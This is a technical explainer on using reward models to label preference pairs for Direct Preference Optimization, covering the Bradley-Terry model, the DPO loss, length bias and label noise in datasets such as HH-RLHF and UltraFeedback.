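# Reward models as preference labellers for Direct Preference Optimization

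## Preference pairs, reward models and Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the original 2023 version, people marked the answers. Developers now often score both answers with a reward model, a separate model that assigns a single number to a prompt and answer, and mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen.

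People and reward models can strongly disagree about which reply is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt is "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The human labeller chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice about breaking the material into parts, setting aside plenty of time for it each day and getting enough rest. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset's human labels, and on average the models scored the rejected reply 5.86 points higher than the chosen one.

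Relabelling keeps the prompt and both answers and changes only which answer is marked as chosen and which as rejected. In this example, the paragraph of advice would become the chosen answer, and DPO would push the model towards it. Most readers would call that a correction, but the original chosen answer was very short, so a reward model that simply scored longer answers higher would have made the same swap.

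### From choices to scores

The link between a score and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B for prompt x depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

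The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward margin of zero gives 50%. Wang and colleagues' study-advice pair has a margin of −5.86, so the reward models predict that a person would pick the dismissive reply about 0.3% of the time. Another of their pairs has two near-identical replies to a request for a running routine, each asking what sort of running or program the user wants. Its margin is 0.0027, which gives a probability of almost exactly 50%. In a third pair, one reply refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies one. The margin of 9.16 gives the refusal a probability above 99.9%.

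To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already had some instruction training and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network to make the human choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows steadily as the rejected answer scores further above the chosen one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it. A raw score of −3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

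This also explains how a reward model can contradict labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary pairs make up most of the data, and that the model learns the pattern they share and gives little weight to the exceptions. Each label also carries limited information. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a chosen answer is often incorrect, because it was only preferred to the alternative shown and both may be wrong.

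### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard way to use preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first stage, developers fit a reward model to the preferences. In the second, they let the language model generate answers and reinforce the high-scoring ones. The model being trained is called the policy, π_θ, and a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The second stage maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. A larger β penalises this movement more heavily.

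Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about this problem, which is that its best solution has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here y is an answer, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

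r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome constant depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward at all:

Loss = −E log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

E stands for the average over all pairs in the dataset, y_w is the chosen answer (the winner), and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). Each term of the form β log( π_θ / π_ref ) is an implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. The loss is the same as the reward model's, with implicit rewards in place of scores. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, because the policy itself provides the rewards. Under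 the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best policy is the same one that the two-stage procedure is meant to find.

A larger β lets the policy reach a low loss with a smaller departure from the reference model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied chance that the chosen answer wins rises only to 53% with β at 0.1, and the loss still has a strong gradient. With β at 0.5, the same shift raises that chance to 67%.

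The 2023 experiments used models of up to six billion parameters. DPO beat the standard reinforcement-learning method of the time at controlling sentiment, and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those comparisons are now dated, but the loss is still used because it is simple. Training uses a fixed file of pairs and a classification objective, and doesn't require sampling new answers.

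### Where the marks come from

The loss does not depend on who or what chose y_w over y_l. The label could come from a person, a reward model or a random draw. Three public datasets recur in experiments on the choice of labeller, and their original labels come from quite different sources.

Bai, Jones and colleagues collected the HH-RLHF preference data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and picked between two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so their choices must be reversed before training a harmless model. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

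Each example in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset pairs two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post, and a human labeller marks the better one. The summaries average about 37 tokens (word fragments).

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by collecting 63,967 prompts and drawing four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the dataset contains no human ratings. Relabelling it with a reward model replaces one AI labeller with another, so the result cannot show how a reward model compares with human labellers.

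Cost was the first reason to use machine labellers with Direct Preference Optimization, which had just dispensed with the reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the expense of human annotation as the motive for AI-labelled datasets. Cui and colleagues make the same case by comparing dataset sizes. The largest human preference set in their comparison has 118,263 pairs, while UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, has 340,025. A reward model can be far smaller than GPT-4. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) scored answers to some 60,000 prompts with reward models of two and seven billion parameters.

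Consistency is a more contentious reason. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and 72.6% among the labellers in OpenAI's work on instruction following. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, but it also repeats its mistakes, so the case for using one depends on how many human labels are actually wrong.

Estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF vary with the method used to detect it. The average margin across Wang and colleagues' ten reward models was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a different reward model scored the human-rejected answer higher in 26% of 160,800 pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program for finding suspicious labels, flagged 39% of the samples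 in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another human-labelled set.

The 25% and 26% are rates of disagreement, and in each case either the reward model or the human label could be wrong. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label their validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, but on 96% of the 500 with the highest. This suggests that the low-margin pairs include bad human labels, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a preference that the crowdworkers lacked. Revel and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4 Turbo and attributed it to the models sharing an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human one.

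The 39% error rate looks too high. If 39% of the human labels were wrong, a perfect labeller would match only 61% of them. But a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's scores matched 67% of the human labels on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. On SHP it matched 68%, where a perfect labeller should have matched 52%. The model could outscore a perfect labeller only by sharing many of the supposed errors.

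The last reason is that much useful data has no preference labels. Developers often want to train a policy on its own answers, which are new text that no person has compared. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, the DPO run began with 7,221 existing pairs, labelled using helpfulness scores already in the dataset. For the next round, the developers took 20,000 new prompts, generated ten answers to each, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score them all.

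### Relabelling and pool labelling

That second round is not relabelling. It is pool labelling: the reward model scores several sampled answers per prompt, and the highest and the lowest become the pair. An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose five answers to one prompt have these lengths and scores:

| Answer | Words | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.2 |
| B | 60 | 1.1 |
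| C | 90 | 0.9 |
| D | 140 | 1.6 |
| E | 220 | 2.4 |

Suppose an existing dataset holds only B and C, and a person chose C. Relabelling compares their scores, 1.1 and 0.9, and makes B the chosen answer. The chosen answer is now the shorter one, but the gap in length is still 30 words. Pool labelling with the same scores pairs E with A and leaves B, C and D out of training. The chosen answer in that pair is 190 words longer than the rejected one.

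A reward model labelling a fixed pair of answers has two possible outputs. If it instead picks a preferred and a rejected answer from a pool, it has 20 possible outputs with five answers and 90 with ten. Relabelling a fixed pair can reverse the length gap between its answers but cannot widen it. Pool labelling selects the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so if scores rise with length, the selected answers will tend to differ in length too. Two reward models that label the same pool will also often pick different answers. The models tuned on their labels are then trained on different texts, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

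Some published work uses a reward model to relabel existing pairs, and some uses one to build new pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the marks that its reward model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and trained with DPO on both the original and the flipped versions. Flipping raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also keeps the pairs fixed, and uses a reward model called FsfairX to check the order of the marks in existing DPO datasets. Shinoda and colleagues scored five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

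### Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Shinoda and colleagues illustrate it with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The first is long, cheerful and full of bold text, and it attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The second is short and correct. FsfairX scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the right one at −3.0468. Under Bradley-Terry, that margin gives the wrong answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred. A hard label records only the winner, so DPO would treat the wrong answer as better, with no indication of how close the scores were.

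Length bias is hard to measure because the longer answer is sometimes better, as it was in the study-advice pair. The longer-chosen share, the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one, therefore cannot distinguish bias from a preference for quality. A better test uses pairs in which the better answer is known and splits them by whether that answer is longer or shorter. On one such benchmark, Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX was correct in 95% of the pairs where the better answer was longer and 78% of those where it was shorter.

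The same problem affects evaluation of the tuned model, because the evaluator is usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In AlpacaEval, the most common set-up in this literature, the tuned model answers 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo acts as both judge and baseline. It compares each of the tuned model's answers with the baseline answer and outputs the probability that the tuned model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily verbosity changes the win rate. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

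Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the judge would have said had both answers been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tuned model wins) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first term is the general difference in quality between the tuned model m and the baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation across instructions, and φ is the weight given to length. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words have a diminishing effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions. They also regularise φ weakly, because otherwise a developer could truncate the answers a model does badly on and the formula would attribute those losses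 to length.

The idea is older than LLM judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied a similar regression to human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did the same, warning that the method is only as good as the regression's model of how length affects preference.

The adjusted figures from Dubois and colleagues support the warning. The control works well for the baseline model, shrinking the swing between concise and verbose prompting from 41 points to 10. It also brings the ranking across models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But for an older GPT-4 version the swing only shrinks from 14 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining swing may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to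 be brief can leave out things the user needed.

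## How changing the labels changes what DPO learns

Relabelling affects the tuned model entirely through the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss as:

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one.

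Reversing the label swaps y_w and y_l. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and the weight is one half under either label, so the reversed label produces exactly the opposite step. Suppose that later in training the policy's implicit reward for answer A is 2 higher than for answer B. The weight is then 0.12 if A is the chosen answer and 0.88 if B is. In this case, a label that contradicts what the policy has learned from other pairs gets about seven times the weight of one that confirms it. This is why *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as turning the error in a flipped pair into a direct gradient on the policy.

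Random errors do limited damage because they partly cancel. If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, and a perfect labeller would always choose the better answer, the average gradient on a pair falls to zero once the policy gives that answer a 1 − ε chance of winning. With 20% random flips, the policy would settle at 80% confidence. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this noise by multiplying the ordinary loss by 1 − ε, subtracting ε times the loss with the labels swapped, and dividing the result by 1 − 2ε. The correction works for random flips at a known rate, but a reward model's errors follow its own scoring pattern. If it scores long answers too highly, the resulting errors all push the policy towards longer answers, and more data only reinforces them.

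### The best policy under a labeller's score

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons of the same two answers, A and B, and A is the chosen answer in a fraction p of them. Let m be the policy's implicit reward for A minus its implicit reward for B. The average loss is:

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = p, or m = log( p / (1 − p) ). *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that expected loss is lowest when the predicted margin equals the log-odds of the label.

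Now suppose the labels come from a score r, and the labeller picks A with the Bradley-Terry probability σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ). The log-odds of that probability are just r(x, A) − r(x, B). At the optimum, then, the implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the labeller's scores do. Writing out the implicit rewards and rearranging gives:

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) · exp( [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] / β )

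If this holds for every pair of answers, the policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same closed form, but here r depends on the labeller. It is the hidden score behind people's choices if humans supplied the labels, and the reward model's score, including its biases, if a reward model did. If that reward model's score is a quality term q plus a length bonus b, the weight splits into exp(q/β) · exp(b/β), and the bonus multiplies the probability of long answers just as real quality would.

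In this ideal case, how the developers paired the answers may not matter. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimum can be the same under any sampling scheme if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but calls this invariance fragile because it depends on that assumption.

A small bias can have a large effect on the ideal policy. Take two answers of equal quality, one longer than the other, and a labeller whose score includes a bonus of 0.4 for the longer one. Labels sampled from that score favour the longer answer σ(0.4) = 60% of the time, which is not far from a coin toss. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.4/β):

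| β | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Longer answer's share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.03 | about 600,000 | over 99.99% |

The last two rows are the realistic ones, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.03 to 0.1. A low β magnifies every difference in score, so at β = 0.1 a real quality advantage of 0.4 would also multiply the odds by 55. The policy is trained on the total difference in score, which doesn't separate quality from length. A shorter answer would have to be better by 0.4 to offset the longer answer's bonus.

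### Hard labels and weak biases

Developers commonly skip the sampling and mark whichever answer scores higher as the winner. In the example, this hard labelling raises the longer answer's share of wins from 60% to 100%, and a bonus of 0.004 would have done the same. In a real case, the autumn-leaves pair from Shinoda and colleagues, the wrong answer narrowly outscored the right one, so hard labelling would mark the wrong answer as the winner.

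Hard labels amplify the length bias only in close pairs, where the difference in quality is smaller than the length bonus. Suppose instead that the shorter answer is better by one point. An unbiased labeller would sample it as the winner 73% of the time, and the length bonus would lower this to 65%. A hard label picks the shorter answer with or without the bonus, so it removes the bias for this pair. The effect of a weak length bias therefore depends on how many close pairs the dataset contains.

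Human labels are usually hard too, in that the dataset records only the winner. But people are inconsistent, so if they slightly prefer longer answers, they might choose the longer one in 600 of a thousand close pairs, and a policy that generalises across those pairs learns a mild preference for length. A reward model with an equally slight bias could choose the longer answer in all thousand.

When one answer always wins, the log-odds are infinite and the loss has no finite optimum. The loss on a pair is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin widens without ever reaching zero. The loss on a whole dataset also has no finite optimum if the dataset is separable, meaning that some policy can give every chosen answer a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Hard labels from a single reward model are always separable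 in principle, because its scores cannot form a cycle. A policy whose implicit reward was ten times the score would match every label, and increasing that to a hundred times the score would lower the loss further.

Human-labelled data is often separable as well, because most pairs have only one label and the policy has billions of parameters to fit it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each answer separately. They prove that at every optimum, the chosen answer's advantage over the rejected one is infinite, whatever the value of β. A larger β only slows the policy's drift towards such an optimum.

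The drift does not necessarily make the chosen answers more likely. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it can keep falling while both lose probability to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. Fisch and colleagues show this in a toy model that treats an answer as a bag of words. Training moves probability towards strings that repeat whichever word is most over-represented in the chosen answer. The chosen answer loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one. Near-identical answers also tend to get near-identical scores, so a hard label is often least informative for these pairs.

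In practice, training stops while the margins are still finite. A pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the policy has already fitted contribute almost nothing to the update. Developers also limit the number of steps and choose a checkpoint using held-out data. Fisch and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each and selected their models on a validation set. These choices matter because DPO enforces its limit on divergence from the reference model only at the optimal solution and not during training, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

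With hard labels, the strength of the policy's length preference depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on the labeller. Two developers could therefore train on identical labels and get models that differ in verbosity. Validation won't reveal the problem if the same reward model labels the validation pairs, because a checkpoint that has over-learned length will still match those labels. To fix this, Fisch and colleagues propose training on the reward model's margins instead of the labels, which gives the loss a finite target.

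### Equal agreement, different biases

Developers often judge a labeller by its rate of agreement with people, which doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements. For example, in an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, people might choose the longer answer 550 times and a reward model might reverse 250 of the labels. That many reversals is realistic, because the reward models described earlier disagreed with about a quarter of the human labels in HH-RLHF, and *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%.

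| Reversals in favour of the longer answer | Reversals in favour of the shorter answer | Longer-chosen share afterwards | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 80 | 64% | 75% |
| 125 | 125 | 55% | 75% |
| 112 | 138 | 52% | 75% |

In the first row, the reward model reverses 38% of the human choices for a shorter answer and 15% of those for a longer one, so the share of pairs in which the longer answer is preferred rises from 55% to 64%. If the model reverses equal numbers of choices in each direction, the share stays the same. The last row is roughly what random errors would produce. People chose the longer answer more often, so random errors reverse more of those choices and move the share towards 50%.

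The difference affects training from the first step, when every pair has the same weight. The original labels contain 100 more pairs that push towards the longer answer than towards the shorter one. The lopsided reversals raise this surplus to 280. If length were the only thing the policy could learn from the labels, the ideal policy at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a longer answer by about 7 with the original labels and by about 315 with the new ones. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.

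A rise to 64% doesn't prove that the labeller is biased, because the 170 overturned choices might all have been careless, like the one involving the "That's a tough one" reply about studying. A share that stays at 55% doesn't prove that the labeller is neutral either, since a reward model could favour long answers to factual questions and short answers to requests for code.

Fisch and colleagues varied how often the longer summary was preferred while keeping the labeller fixed. They trained a reward model on the human labels in TL;DR and used it to relabel all the pairs. The longer summary won in 61% of them, counting a summary as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens. From these relabelled pairs they selected training sets of 30,000 in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The tuned policies improved on the starting model across the whole range, but the sets that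 mostly favoured short summaries were harder to learn from. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the policies, and it was biased towards length. A policy that had learned to be brief would lose points for brevity itself, so the lower scores on those sets do not show how much real quality was missing.

### Answers that the pairs do not contain

The ideal result assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the policy might give, but a fixed dataset often has only two answers per prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still behave arbitrarily on answers outside the data. In a related result from Pan and colleagues, a training step leaves the probability of an absent answer unchanged. If both answers to a medical question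 are wrong, labelling either one as preferred does not directly train the policy to produce the right answer.

Kim and colleagues show that a training step raises the probability of an answer in the data if that answer wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if the share is smaller. Reversing one label changes this share by a third for an answer with three opponents, but from zero to one or from one to zero for an answer that appears in only one pair. Relabelling errors therefore do more harm in datasets with a single pair per prompt.

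The theorems assume that training can adjust each answer separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Kim and colleagues tested this by taking one training step on one pair. The chosen answer gained probability, the rejected answer lost some, and unrelated answers barely moved, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained. When they took a step on a whole dataset, these side effects accumulated and many chosen answers became less likely.

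A preference for length could spread in the same way. If the longer answer wins in thousands of pairs like one with answers of 60 and 90 words, the policy may learn a general tendency to continue, and then produce answers of, say, 220 words, longer than any it was trained on. The loss does not determine how far this happens, so it has to be measured.

### When the score and the policy do not fit

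The derivation also assumes that a single score can describe the preferences. Wills and colleagues show that this requires the log-odds of the comparisons around any cycle of three answers to add up to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. A score that fits both comparisons implies that they prefer A to C 69% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no score can fit all three comparisons, however large the model, even though the ranking is consistent.

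Labels sampled from a reward model's scores automatically satisfy DPO's assumption that preferences come from a single score for each response. But the reward model learned those scores from the same human preferences, which it had to reduce to single numbers. Relabelling therefore moves the mismatch from the policy's training to the reward model's instead of removing it.

A different problem arises when the score is sound but the policy cannot represent it. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so its implicit rewards cannot match every possible score. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO picks, from the implicit rewards available to the policy, the one whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs.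 The frequency of each pair therefore affects what the policy learns, unless the policy can match the true score exactly.

Their example has three answers with true scores of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy that starts by giving each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best answer, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. It therefore cannot raise the middle answer's probability without lowering the best answer's. The example assumes unlimited labels, drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true scores.

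Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst. The middle answer wins 73% of them. The policy can match this only by increasing θ, which makes the best answer less likely. If the comparisons are mostly between the best answer and the middle one, θ falls and the best answer gains. With β at 1 and only one type of comparison in the data, the results are:

| Comparisons in the data | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average true score |
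|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Best against middle | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |

Training on the first set of comparisons makes the policy worse, even though no label in the data is biased. According to Gopalan and colleagues, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average score.

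This is another reason to keep the pairs fixed when comparing labellers. Relabelling changes which answers win but not how often any two answers are paired, while pool labelling changes both. The theorem isn't specifically about length, but it suggests a further risk when a reward model's score combines length and factual accuracy. A policy can easily vary length, but accuracy may depend on knowledge it lacks, so the closest score the policy can represent may keep most of the length bonus and lose some of the reward for accuracy.

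It is less clear how much misspecification harms a full-sized model. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds a free offset to each answer's implicit reward to make up for what the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The offsets could also absorb the effect of wrong labels, so misspecification may account for only part of AuxDPO's advantage over DPO.

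### The quality of the chosen answers

Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected answer in a pair matters more, using an eight-billion-parameter model and prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2. They collected answers of varying quality to each prompt and scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. They sorted five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst, then built training sets from different combinations of tiers. This is a form of pool labelling, since the reward model's scores determined which answers went into each pair.

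Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval. When it was trained on UltraFeedback prompts with the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always chosen, replacing the worst rejected answers with high-tier ones lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. The Open Assistant results showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 5.7 points, while results for the rejected tiers differed by at most 1.7 points.

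In experiments by Pan and colleagues, improving the chosen answers helped DPO more than widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the average reward margin from 1.34 to 4.51, the win rate rose by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the margin roughly constant raised it by 7 to 9 points. They also compared DPO with supervised training on the chosen answers alone. DPO, with rejected answers sampled from the current policy, reached 37.6%, and supervised training reached 35.8%, so most of the improvement over the 12.7% baseline evidently came from imitating good answers.

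These experiments measure quality by the Skywork model's score, so the top tier includes answers the model overrates as well as good ones. The length-controlled win rate removes some of the advantage of longer answers but not the effect of other preferences shared by the reward model and the judge. The gains also did not extend to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where every model trained on the Open Assistant pairs scored below the starting model.

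Relabelling can improve the chosen answer only to the level of the other answer in the pair. In the earlier invented pool of five answers, relabelling raised the chosen answer's score from 0.9 to 1.1, while pool labelling raised it to 2.4.

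## Deciding whether to replace human labels

Replacing human labels with those from a reward model changes the labels only on pairs where the two disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the pairs, and the model is right in a share q of those disagreements, the proportion of correct labels changes by d(2q − 1). With d at 25%, a model that is right in 60% of the disagreements adds 5 percentage points, while one that is right in 45% subtracts 2.5. Scoring the dataset with the reward model gives d. Estimating q is harder, because someone has to judge which answer is better, and in some pairs neither is.

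### How often reward models disagree with existing labels

*When Data is the Algorithm* applied the reward model FsfairX to five open DPO datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), its scores contradicted 20% to 30% of the existing labels. The share was lower in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected answers are programs with deliberately inserted bugs and the worse answer is easier to spot.

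HelpSteer2 is the only one of the five with labels based on human ratings. Its annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the study marked the answer with the higher mean score as chosen. An answer could score higher by being wordier and more complex, so some of the contradictions may come from the averaging rather than the annotators. FsfairX had trained on UltraFeedback, so the figure for that dataset is not an independent check. GPT-4 also gave some UltraFeedback pairs equal scores, which makes their order arbitrary.

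A disagreement rate for one reward model also conceals how much reward models disagree with each other. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, scored HH-RLHF with eight public reward models and counted how many preferred the answer that the human labeller had chosen:

| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
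|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On 56% of the pairs in this dataset, some of the eight reward models agreed with the human label and others did not, so the new label for those pairs depends on which model the developer uses.

### What the disputed pairs look like

In one pair where none of the eight models matched the human label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The labeller chose a reply that suggests asking the dog what it needs over one that recommends a large dog bed, a pillow and toys. Reversing that label is clearly an improvement. In another pair, where only a few models matched the label, the user asks which breed of dog is smallest. The chosen reply admits to not knowing, and the rejected one asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind.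 Neither answers the question, so reversing the label achieves little.

To find out how common each kind is, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of the four agreement groups and had three people label them again. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these annotators could answer that both replies were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers then sorted the problems into six sources:

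| Source of unreliability | No model agreed with the label | Annotators called both replies bad | Annotators disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | 9% | 36% | 4% |

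The first column covers only pairs where the new annotators also rejected the original label, so it overstates how often a unanimous vote of reward models identifies a mistake. All the percentages come from small samples, but the contrast with the last column, where people disagreed with each other, is large. Only 2% of those cases were mistakes, and 94% reflected differences in taste, criteria or thresholds. For example, if one reply suggests that a traveller go shopping and the other suggests the zoo, a reward model cannot determine which the traveller would enjoy.

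Pairs with two bad replies are a problem for any labeller. If both replies give workable advice on cheating in an exam, either label trains the policy to prefer one set of cheating advice to the other. Such pairs are common in the harmlessness data, which may be why the reward models disagreed more there.

### Why a model can label better than its own training data

Several of the reward models in this literature were trained on the same labels they later correct. This can work because a model can learn patterns that hold across many pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a direct answer and an evasive one. The direct answer is always better, but each labeller has a 25% chance of picking the wrong one by accident. The chance that half or more of the labels are wrong is below one in a million. A reward model that learns a single rule from these pairs will almost certainly learn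 to prefer the direct answer, and when it relabels them it will correct all of the 25 or so mistakes. But the model has to generalise, because one trained long enough to memorise individual labels will reproduce the mistakes.

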